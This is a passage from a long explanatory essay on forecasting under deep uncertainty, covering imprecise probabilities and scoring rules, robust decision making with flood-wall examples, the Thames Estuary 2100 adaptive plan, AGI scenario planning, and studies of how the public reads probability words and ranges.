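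A maximin forecaster reports a single probability, which depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% gets the same penalty whatever happens, so the forecaster reports 50% if their range of probabilities includes it and otherwise the end of the range nearest 50%. For a range of 10% to 40%, that is 40%. For a range of 30% to 70%, the forecaster would report 50% under the Brier score but about 58% under another proper score that Schervish and colleagues describe. A system built to be cautious in this way would produce forecasts that look like beliefs but partly reflect the scoring rule.

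A forecaster can also report two prices, the most they would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and the least they would sell one for. The gap between the prices should show how unsure they are. But a forecaster who suspects that their trading partner knows the outcome can avoid a loss only by offering to buy at zero and sell at $1. Those prices reflect the suspicion and contain no information about the event.

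In the scheme proposed by Singh and colleagues, the forecaster has no basis for weighting the probabilities in a range, so the person using the forecast supplies a rule, such as taking the average or the worst case. The user pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the gain from acting on the forecast. The forecaster then never does better by lying than by being honest, but may do equally well. For example, if the user always takes the midpoint, reporting a range of 10% to 40% leads to the same action and the same pay as reporting 25%.

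The proposed solution is to choose the weighting of the range's two ends at random after the forecaster has reported. Beforehand, the user announces only how likely each weighting is. If the forecaster replaces 10–40% with 25%, the user will take an action the forecaster considers wrong whenever the draw gives one end more weight than the other. Singh and colleagues prove that reporting the honest range is strictly best if every weighting has some chance of being drawn and each probability has its own best action.

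Many real users don't meet that last condition. A user with a single threshold of 25% would take the same action for 10–40% as for 5–45% at every draw, so the payment can't distinguish the two ranges. A flood agency would also hesitate to choose at random between the best and worst cases, though it could act as it liked and use the draw only to calculate the payment.

The scheme does not solve the training problem either. If a developer used the random score to fit a model to outcomes from a source with a fixed frequency, the model would score best by reporting that one frequency with no range. Singh and colleagues leave machine-learning applications for later work. In practice, a more dependable way to get a range is probably to fit several defensible models separately and show where they disagree, as the flood hydrologists did. That range is only as wide as the disagreement among the chosen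 models, and it misses any error they share.

### Should probabilities be sharp?

Some philosophers think a rational person should have a single probability for everything. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) supports this with two bets offered one straight after the other, which can be recast as contracts offered to a water company. The first contract gains $15 if the winter is dry and loses $10 if it is wet, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If the probability of a wet winter is *p*, the first is worth 15 − 25*p* on average and the second 25*p* − 10, so the first is worth taking when *p* is below 0.6 and the second when *p* is above 0.4. Anyone with a single probability will therefore take at least one of them.

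A company with a range of 30% to 70% might refuse both contracts. The first has an expected loss of $2.50 at one end of the range, and the second has the same expected loss at the other end. If the company considers the contracts one at a time and judges each by its worst expected result (the maximin rule), it refuses both and misses the guaranteed gain from accepting them together. Elga argues that refusing both is irrational when the company knows that both offers are coming, and that no plausible rule for choosing with ranges explains why.

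One reply is that the company should choose a plan for both contracts at the start. Taking both beats refusing both whatever the weather, so the company can rule out refusing both and keep to that decision. Elga objects that the company's attitude to the second contract would then depend on what it did with the first, although nothing about the second has changed. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answered in 2014 that Elga demands too much of people who make decisions in sequence. A company that refuses both also loses nothing it owned, and missing a free $5 is a weaker sign of irrationality than accepting a certain loss.

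The impossibility theorem gives advocates of sharp probabilities a second argument. The philosopher James Joyce has defended both the view that closeness to the truth makes beliefs rational and the view that beliefs may be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalized version of the theorem to argue that nobody can hold both. If they are right, a defender of ranges has to say what, other than accuracy, makes a range good.

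Sharp probabilities can also convey more information than their critics admit. The owner of the bent coin can give a single probability for the next toss and still show his ignorance of its bias in the probabilities he gives for sequences of ten tosses. A forecasting system could also publish joint probabilities for several events.

Elga's argument is about how one person should believe and choose, though, and a forecasting system serves many people. Users can turn a published range into a single probability by choosing weights, but they can't recover the range from an average. That is a good reason to publish the range, even if each user should settle on a single number. Users who act on the range should consider their decisions together, as the water company should have done.

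### Declining to answer, and saying what was left out

A system can also abstain. Under the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a language model gets a better expected score by abstaining when its confidence is below a stated threshold. A system with a range of probabilities could apply a similar rule to each user's threshold for acting. If the range lies above 5% but includes 25%, the system would advise a user with a 5% threshold to take protective action, and tell a user with a 25% threshold that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

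Answering only "I don't know" discards information, because it leaves the user with "0 to 100%" when the system might have been able to rule out anything above 40%. The user still has to act, and will probably keep doing what they were doing before, which may be the riskier option. Abstaining can also make a system's record look better than it is. A system with a Brier score of 0.05 on 70 easy questions and 0.25 on 30 hard ones averages 0.11, but if it skips the hard ones, its reported score is 0.05. So its developers need to publish how often it abstained and on which questions.

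Some omissions from a forecast are easier to describe than to measure. Most of the COVID-19 models depended on assumptions about policy and behavior, and hospitals would have known when to stop relying on a forecast if it had included the sentence "this range assumes that people keep their distance as they do now." The river outlook for Grand Forks could have included a warning that its graph had no measurements at such heights. Such statements are most useful when they name a condition that the reader can check. Attaching the same warning to every forecast doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

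In *Beyond Quantification* (2025), Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues argue that some uncertainty shouldn't be expressed as a number. They accept that it makes sense to tell a doctor that a bacterial infection is 70% likely. But they also describe a patient whose frequent visits with vague, changing complaints might indicate domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, and what to write in the notes when a disclosure could put the patient in danger. More data would not settle these questions, because people can reasonably interpret the situation differently and disagree about the right response. Delacroix and colleagues call this *hermeneutic* uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge.

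Delacroix and colleagues would have the system suggest that the doctor allow more time for the patient's own account, instead of giving a score. A program that reviews school essays might mark which of its comments concern technical errors and which concern contested interpretations. They want professional groups, including patients' advocates in medicine, to decide what such messages contain and when they appear. They fear that doctors and teachers who see only the measurable uncertainties will gradually lose the ability to notice the others.

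They offer no trial showing that such messages help or that percentages do this damage. Their proposal also still needs some measurement. A prompt about family circumstances appears for some patients and not for others, so it works as an alert, and a hospital would need to know how often it appears needlessly and how many abused patients it misses. The sepsis model showed the risk of not checking. But a percentage can only inform the decision about what to do after the prompt, much as the town and the farmers' agreement on a flood probability didn't settle whether to build the wall.

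The same limit applies to decisions that change the person who makes them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganizing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to. A system can estimate the student's chance of admission or employment, but it can't determine how the student will value that life after living it. Ji argues that a score can make such a future look more settled than it is, and wants systems to acknowledge this limit openly. In practice, that would mean giving the employment figure with a plain statement that it doesn't cover how the student will come to value the life they chose.

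## How can decisions be made from ranges of scenarios?

A town with four conflicting flood curves still has to decide whether to build a wall. It can start from the walls it might build and work out when each would be a mistake, rather than keep arguing about which curve is right. This requires less from forecasters, because people who disagree about the curves may still agree on a wall that does tolerably well under all of them.

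The best-known method of this kind is *robust decision making*, developed largely at RAND. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. The method grew out of an argument at RAND over combat models. When a British task force set off on its two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the models' supporters to predict the war before the ships arrived. The supporters declined, saying the models gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use that insight was. One answer is that a model too crude to predict a war, or a flood, may still show which plans fail and under what conditions.

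### Three plans for one estuary

The method has four steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

1. List the options, the goals and the things nobody can predict.
2. Simulate every option in many possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures in which an option works from those in which it fails.
4. Use those conditions to improve the options or invent new ones, then test again.

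Suppose a town on an estuary can do nothing, build a high wall now, or build a lower wall on foundations that let the town add height later. The table gives each option's total cost in millions, including flood damage. Each figure in brackets is the option's *regret*, the difference between its cost and the lowest cost of any option in the same future.

| Option | Low water | Middle water | High water | Worst regret |
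|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 60 (5) | 200 (110) | 110 |
| Build high now | 80 (80) | 80 (25) | 90 (0) | 80 |
| Expandable wall | 40 (40) | 55 (0) | 110 (20) | 40 |

Doing nothing fails when the water is high, and the high wall wastes money when the water is low. A town that began with only those two options might have invented the expandable wall at the fourth step. The expandable wall is the cheapest option only when the water reaches the middle level, but its worst regret, 40, is the smallest of any option. Choosing the option with the smallest worst regret is called *minimax regret*.

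The choice of wall can depend on the rule. The maximin rule from the previous section compares the worst results themselves, so it leads to the high wall, which never costs more than 90.

Minimax regret also has the awkward property that adding an option the town rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an engineer proposes a barrage that would cost 200, 150 and 20 in the three futures. The town rejects it because its worst regret is 200. But the barrage lowers the minimum cost under high water from 90 to 20, which raises the expandable wall's worst regret to 90 and leaves the high wall's at 80. The town would therefore switch from the expandable wall to the high wall.

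### How much the probabilities matter

With probabilities for the three futures, the town can compare average costs instead:

| Probability of low, middle and high water | Do nothing | Build high now | Expandable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 19 | 80.5 | 45.75 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 72 | 83 | 64 |

Doing nothing is cheapest with the first set of probabilities, and the expandable wall is cheapest with the second. If the first set is right, the wall costs the town nearly 27 million more on average than doing nothing. A town with good evidence for the first set might reasonably decide that the wall's robustness isn't worth the extra cost.

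The town can also work backwards by finding which probabilities would favor each option. If the probability of middle water stays at 20%, doing nothing is cheapest when the probability of high water is below about 24%. The expandable wall is cheapest between 24% and 62%, and the high wall is cheapest above that. A forecast of "30% to 50%" for high water, though vague, would therefore be enough to choose the expandable wall. If the forecast were "10% to 40%", the town could not yet choose, but it would know that better evidence about whether the probability exceeds 24% was worth paying for.

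### Searching thousands of futures

Real applications use far more than three futures. In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared four policies for cutting greenhouse gases: no action, a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, and the tax and subsidy together. Their model simulated producers choosing between energy technologies and had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly producers learn from each other.

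A search algorithm found 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible while still reproducing the economic and energy record from 1950 to 2000. Their emissions in the middle of this century varied by up to a factor of ten, so the historical record did little to narrow the range of possible emissions.

The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two. The tax alone had slightly lower regret when new technologies spread easily or climate damage was small, and the combination had much lower regret elsewhere. The researchers had based this conclusion on only six of the thirty inputs, so they used another algorithm to search the rest for futures that would overturn it. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

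That last search is a good habit, but it covers only cases the model can produce, so it would not have found an error in the model itself, such as the one in the rating curve at Grand Forks.

Later studies automate the third step with *scenario discovery*. A common algorithm starts with all the simulated futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. This might produce a rule such as "the plan fails if the sea rises more than 60 centimetres and the pumps arrive late". Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the rule covers 200 futures, of which 160 are failures. The rule then captures 80% of the failures and is simple enough for a planner to remember and check. A more complicated rule might capture more failures but be harder to use.

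Public agencies use these methods. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) mentions work by the US government and seven states on water shortages in the Colorado River Basin, among other cases. There is less evidence that the methods lead to better decisions. Researchers have tested some of the tools in laboratories and in the field, but practitioners want many more of these evaluations.

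### Starting from a best guess

*Info-gap theory*, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a single best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a plan becomes unacceptable. With a best guess *x*₀ for the rise in the water and a limit *L* on the cost,

robustness of a plan = the largest *h* for which the cost stays at or below *L* whenever the rise is within *h* of *x*₀.

Suppose low, middle and high water in the town mean rises of 20, 50 and 100 centimetres, with costs changing in a straight line between them. If the best guess is 50 centimetres, these are the errors each option can absorb:

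| Option | Limit of 100 million | Limit of 70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14 cm | 4 cm |
| Build high now | at least 50 cm | none |
| Expandable wall | 41 cm | 14 cm |

The high wall is the most robust option if the town can afford 100 million and the least robust if it can afford only 70 million, because the wall would then exceed the budget even if the guess is right. The town can make this calculation without probabilities and see how its choice depends on what it can tolerate.

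Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, has called it "voodoo decision theory". He objects that it searches outwards from the guess and stops at the first failure, even though the guess is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. With the limit at 70 million, the expandable wall scores 14 centimetres, and it would still score 14 if it collapsed at a rise of 95 centimetres and caused a billion in damage. Sniedovich also argues that the method is just the maximin rule confined to a neighbourhood of the guess.

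Ben-Haim replies that a worst case over everything that might happen can be unboundedly bad, which gives no guidance, and that his method looks for acceptable results, not the best worst case. Planners often have a best estimate, and info-gap is a useful check on how much error in that estimate their plan can absorb. But when the estimate is little more than a guess, the town needs to look at the whole range.

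### Plans that change as the water rises

The expandable wall saves money because the town can wait for evidence before spending more. An *adaptive pathway* is a plan that sets out such steps in advance, with measurements to show when each is due. Aid agencies use similar triggers to release money before a disaster. The best-known adaptive pathway is the plan that protects London.

England's Environment Agency published its first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that close against storm tides. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years, the defences protect 1.42 million people. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes behind them. It reviews these indicators every five years and updates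 the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The agency keeps the planned height of the defences fixed for each phase and moves only the dates. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency raises the walls to the same height sooner. A forecast error therefore affects when the money is spent more than what it is spent on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, now presents its sea-level projections in a form that suits such plans. It shows the range of years in which the sea might reach a given height, as well as the range of heights the sea might reach by a given year.

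One limit the agency set in the London plan is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often to protect the walls upstream, which leaves less time for maintenance and gets in the way of ships. In its first four decades or so, the barrier closed about 200 times, or roughly five times a year.

The first full update, in 2023, moved two of the main dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes:

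| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) describes four options for the barrier: improving it, adding areas to store floodwater, building a new one, or building one with locks so that boats can pass during more frequent closures. The agency originally favored improving the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When it recalculated the costs and benefits, the differences between the options were much smaller, so it kept them all open. If it had committed to an option in 2012, it would have relied on figures that it later revised.

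Delaying a decision works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. The agency allows 30 years between choosing an option for the barrier and having it in operation, so it can't wait until the barrier closes 50 times a year to start planning. It has to project when that will happen, and for the ten-year review it used the highest rate of sea-level rise in the UK's 2018 climate projections. The adaptive plan therefore still depends on forecasts, though less than a single wall built for 2100 would.

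Some indicators also give clearer warnings than others. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. River flows seem to be increasing too, but they vary so much from year to year that the Environment Agency could not tell whether the change was due to chance. A trigger based on river flow might therefore prompt action when there is no lasting change, or prompt it too late.

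The town's example can include the cost of a late warning. The expandable wall costs 110 under high water if the town adds height in time, but 200 if it reacts too late. Using the average cost under high water, the wall still has the smallest worst regret unless the chance of a late reaction is above two thirds. But with the probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, doing nothing becomes cheaper on average once that chance passes about 30%. A town has a good reason to build high now if it doubts that its future leaders will act on the measurements.

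### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. Future warming depends on emissions, which depend on population, technology and policy. For the IPCC's 2000 report on emissions, writers described several ways the world might develop, called *storylines*, and six modelling groups turned them into numbers. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider and others pressed for probabilities, or at least for a "most likely" scenario. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, written mostly by researchers who had served as IPCC authors, reports that the scenario writers insisted this would be misleading, because technology and society were too uncertain and also react to forecasts. For example, a widely believed forecast of high emissions might lead governments to cut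 them.

The case for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that users need them. The town can't judge whether the expandable wall is worth its price without some idea of how likely high water is. If the experts don't give probabilities, users will assume their own, perhaps by treating the middle scenario as the forecast or all scenarios as equally likely. A scenario's label can also suggest how likely it is. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, called a scenario with relatively high emissions "business-as-usual", which a reader could easily take to mean "what will probably happen".

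How useful a probability for future emissions is depends on who is deciding. A large government choosing its own emissions policy gains little from a probability that covers its own choice, and it needs to know what each policy would lead to. But the town has almost no influence on global emissions, so they are an outside risk to it, like the weather. The argument that people can change the outcome is therefore no reason for the town to go without an estimate.

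The IPCC's most recent full assessment didn't assign probabilities to its five core scenarios, but it gave ranges for how the climate would respond within each. A "likely" range for sea level in 2100 therefore applies only to one path of emissions. The assessment also showed two kinds of sea-level projection together. One covered processes that scientists understand fairly well, and gave probabilities. The other covered rapid loss of the ice sheets, and gave figures for how high the sea might rise but no probability, because confidence in the science was low. Low confidence here means that nobody has a firm basis for saying how likely the ice is to collapse, which is different from saying that collapse is unlikely.

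Even when scientists give a probability, it may be too vague for a particular decision. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "extremely unlikely" means anything from 0 to 5%. A flood manager might build a defence if the chance of a flood were 5% but not if it were 1%.

Many practitioners of robust decision making now accept probabilities but add them at the end, when people are ready to choose between options. In the town, people would first find the 24% threshold and then debate whether the true value is above or below it. This order stops people from rejecting a plan by attacking a forecast that would not have changed the plan. They still need to have the debate when the threshold falls in the middle of the experts' range.

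### Likelihoods hidden in the choice of futures

An analyst who refuses to state probabilities can still rely on them implicitly, because leaving out a future treats it as impossible. Suppose the town adds a fourth future, in which an ice sheet collapses and the three options cost 400, 100 and 250. The expandable wall's worst regret rises to 150, and the high wall, with a worst regret of 80, becomes the choice. The minimax rule gives the new future full influence however improbable it is, so someone has to make at least a rough judgement about whether it is likely enough to include.

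Counting futures raises the same problem. Suppose the town prefers the option whose regret is at most 30 in the most futures. Each of the three options passes in two of the three futures. If the analyst splits low water into three versions with identical costs, doing nothing passes in four out of five futures and each wall in only two, even though nothing about the estuary has changed. Readers can also easily mistake "this plan succeeds in 80% of our simulations" for an 80% chance of success, when the percentage depends on how the analyst sampled the futures.

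Advocates of ordinary probability point out that, under fairly general conditions, any option worth considering is the best one under some set of probabilities. They argue that whoever builds the expandable wall is therefore acting as if they held such probabilities, and might as well state them so that others can object. The best reply is that the same wall can be the best choice under many different sets. One council member may put the probability of high water at 30% and another at 60%, and they can vote for the same plan without settling their difference. They lose this advantage when their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the best plan changes.

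These are reasons for analysts to publish how they chose the futures, including which ones they rejected. Robalino and Lempert, for example, allowed no technology to spread faster than the fastest ever observed. That limit was sensible, but it excluded futures in which clean energy spreads faster than any technology before it.

### What AI can add

Detailed simulators are slow. If one run takes an hour, testing 20 plans in 5,000 futures takes 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years on one computer. An analyst can instead run the simulator 2,000 times, which takes about 12 weeks, and train a neural network to predict its results. The network then estimates the remaining cases in moments, so analysts can practically test more plans and revise them during meetings with decision-makers.

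The network is least reliable where it has seen few examples, and plans tend to fail in unusual futures. If a plan fails in only 3% of futures, the network could miss two thirds of those failures and still be 98% accurate. Weather models trained to minimize average error had a related weakness on record-breaking days. Analysts should therefore rerun the original simulator on the futures where the network predicts that a plan will be close to failure, and on a sample of the others. Even a network that copied the simulator perfectly would reproduce all of the simulator's faults.

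Language models can help at an earlier stage, by suggesting futures that nobody had thought to simulate. They write plausible scenarios quickly, but ten fluent stories may differ only in their details. Asking several models may add less variety than it seems, since they tend to make similar forecasting errors. Writing a good scenario also requires working out what its assumptions imply, and models have struggled to do this for assumptions such as rapid AI progress.

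A planner could test a set of AI-written scenarios by translating each into inputs for a simulator. If the inputs cluster together, the scenarios are less diverse than they look. If no scenario makes a plan fail in a way that the planner's ordinary search missed, the set adds little to the test of that plan. Planners should test human experts' scenarios the same way, since a detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable.

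Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used language models for a related task, helping to write a scenario analysis. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the text of their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report doesn't show how varied or useful the models' scenarios would be without such close supervision.

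### Planning for a date nobody knows

That report is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which it defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of this are unusually fragile. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. In the same survey, the date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later, in 2116, even though the two questions sound similar.

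Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They separate investments that are useful on any timetable, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from policies that depend on a particular one. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful systems will come soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if they will come slowly.

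The report points out that overpreparation does harm, though this is harder to see than the harm of being caught unprepared. Poorly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued, so some of the most important entries in a regret table would be blank. The report still gives some weight to the argument that decision-makers should prepare for the earliest date because being caught unprepared seems so much worse than preparing too early. But that argument could also justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always some catastrophe that a little more might prevent.

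The report recommends concrete triggers for rethinking plans that assume a slow arrival, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But it also warns against letting such indicators set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger starts a review, as the Thames plan's indicators do, and the response is decided during that review.

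Such a plan for AI lacks advantages that the Thames plan has. London has a century of sea-level measurements, four options for the barrier, and 30 years to build one of them. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time. Tide gauge readings are public, but much of the best data on how far AI has automated AI research belongs to the companies doing that research, and they may be reluctant to share it.

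## Which ways of showing uncertainty do people understand and trust?

Readers can misunderstand a forecast even when the forecaster has calculated the probability correctly. In 1997, many people in Grand Forks read two river forecasts as a minimum and a maximum, which the forecasters had not meant.

Suppose an AI system gives a 20% chance that a river will overflow its flood wall. A resident understands the forecast if she would expect a flood after about one in five such forecasts. She trusts the source if she thinks the people behind it are honest and competent. She relies on the system well if she follows it when its forecast is more accurate than her own judgment and ignores it when it isn't. She can do any of these without the others, and most experiments measure only one or two.

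### Words against numbers

The IPCC gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings, such as more than 90% for "very likely" and less than 33% for "unlikely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether readers take the words that way. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and stated the probability they thought each one meant. In every sample, their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

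When people read probability words as closer to 50% than intended, small risks look larger and near-certainties look doubtful. Someone who takes "very unlikely" (less than 10%) to mean 30% may pay for protection they don't need, and someone who takes "very likely" to mean 65% may skip a precaution that is worth its cost only when the probability is above 80%.

One group in the test could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's answers were closer to the intended meanings, varied less, and distinguished better between the terms. This was true in all the samples. Putting numbers in the sentence therefore works better than providing a table of definitions, perhaps because few people look anything up while reading.

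Budescu would also change the definitions to fit how people already use the words. About 40% of British and Australian answers agreed with definitions based on Americans' everyday usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Part of that gain comes from widening narrow ranges, such as the IPCC's ten-point range for "very likely". A wider range includes more answers even if nobody understands the word any better, and it gives readers less information. To address this, Budescu would let authors print a narrower range beside the word when the evidence supports one.

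People can also interpret the same phrase differently for different events. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, reports that a person who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%.

Even when two phrases convey the same probability, they can leave different impressions of the science. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility":

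| Response | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability understood | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Completed the phrase with a sea-level rise that no model had projected | 60% | 11% |

In the last row, participants seem to have taken "unlikely" to describe things the evidence rules out. Trouble reading the graph of projections doesn't explain this result, because the 86% who answered all three questions about the graph correctly picked impossible values as often as the rest did.

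In another experiment, 414 people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. For a forecast of warming in Australia, "a small possibility" produced much higher estimates than "unlikely". The gap between the two groups' averages was 1.17 times the typical spread within a group, which means the average person who read "a small possibility" gave a higher estimate than about 88% of those who read "unlikely". For a forecast of lower rainfall in Africa, the gap was only 0.21 times the spread, so how much "unlikely" lowers people's estimates depends a lot on the subject.

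In one study, 802 people read a projection attributed to the IPCC. They inferred about as much agreement among scientists from "10–33%" as from "a small probability", and more than from "unlikely". The wording did not affect how worried they were, and none of these results shows which phrase leads to better decisions.

### What a range does to trust

Officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this is true in five experiments with 5,780 people.

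In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal hedge. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

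The researchers then combined their four online experiments. These are the average effect sizes, compared with readers who saw no uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore reduces readers' trust in a figure very little, and hardly affects their trust in the people who publish it. Saying only that the figure may be wrong reduces trust more, which seems reasonable, since readers then have to guess by how much. Adding the word "estimated" doesn't reduce trust, but only because readers don't notice it. In the third experiment, people who read "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did.

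Small changes in format may also affect trust. In that experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" caused no clear loss of trust in the number, while "116,000 (±99,000)" did, although both describe the same range. A later experiment with a national sample and figures on migration found no significant loss of trust with either format, so the earlier difference is weak evidence for preferring one over the other.

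In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some readers a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed the range but apparently took little from its size. They saw only one figure and had nothing to compare it with, so this may not apply to someone who checks a weather app every morning and sees the range widen before a storm. But for a one-off forecast, the publisher probably needs to say whether the range is wider or narrower than usual.

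A fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000 might be a real improvement or hardly any change. A reader who trusts the figure of 116,000 as much after seeing that range as before may not have taken it in. Unchanged trust is therefore less clearly good news, because none of the trust scores can distinguish readers who understood the range and still respected the source from readers who skipped over it.

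The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. An article about the labour market gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (an effect size of 0.19) and did not change trust in the number or in the statisticians. All five experiments concerned facts about the present or past. People may react differently to a range around a forecast, because they will later see whether the outcome fell within it.

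### Twenty-five years of weather research

In 2026 the Met Office announced a review of 25 years of research on probability forecasts. According to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the research suggests that people can understand these forecasts, contrary to the usual assumption.

*Probability forecasts* (Mylne, 2026) is a two-part review that covers first how ensembles work and then whether people will understand them. It is peer-reviewed but not independent. Ken Mylne is a Met Office scientist who specializes in applying ensembles, and the Public Weather Service, through which the Met Office provides its public forecasts, funded the work. In his 2023 review of the same question, Mylne noted that the Met Office would soon rely on ensembles alone, so his employer had good reason to hope that the public could cope with them.

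The evidence he cites is stronger than that background might suggest. Much of it comes from a systematic search that Joseph Ripberger and colleagues published in 2022, which found 327 relevant studies. They concluded that average people can make sense of probabilities if forecasters present them well, and that probabilities then generally improve decisions. They cite 15 of the studies for their finding that people decide better, trust more or understand more when forecasters give a probability instead of just saying what will happen. A study could support that finding even if it showed only that people trusted the forecast more.

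In one experiment by the Met Office and the University of Exeter, students won money by choosing the more probable of two weather outcomes. Those who saw only a single predicted temperature chose correctly 68.5% of the time. Those who also saw the uncertainty chose correctly 85.2% of the time, whether they studied business, science or the humanities. Most of the gain came from questions designed to need more than the single temperature. In a follow-up, students with the extra information did marginally worse on questions where the single temperature was enough. They answered faster with a graph of the uncertainty than with a table, but perhaps made a few more mistakes.

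Students are unusually comfortable with numbers, so the Met Office and Cambridge statisticians built an online game in which more than 8,000 people ran an ice-cream stall. Players used a rain forecast better when it gave a percentage than when it showed the same information with symbols or as "high", "medium" or "low". Those who saw only a rain symbol overestimated the chance of rain. The players volunteered through social media, which probably left out many people who dislike this sort of puzzle, but the game is still much better evidence about the public than a study of undergraduates.

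Percentages can also confuse people. Some understand the number but not what it refers to, and take "a 30% chance of rain" to mean that it will rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. In one study that Mylne describes, adding the chance of no rain reduced these mistakes. People also tend to think a forecast is more accurate when it gives a 70% chance of sun than when it gives a 30% chance of rain.

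When the firm Navigator showed Met Office users possible designs, they liked the word "chance" and a plain percentage beside a weather symbol. They understood the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" less well, and some thought "73%" was too precise to believe. That complaint matters for AI systems because they can give a probability to the nearest percentage point whether or not their track record supports that much detail.

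People who use weather forecasts find out within a day or two whether it rained, and after a few years they have a rough sense of how often rain follows a 30% forecast. Someone who reads an AI system's only forecast of a coup or a new law gets no such practice, and changing the forecast's layout can't provide it.

### Cones, dots and fans

The best-known picture of forecast uncertainty is probably the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws to show where the centre of a storm may go. At each lead time, the agency makes the cone just wide enough to have contained two thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years. The storm's centre therefore ends up outside the cone about a third of the time, and wind and flooding reach well beyond the centre.

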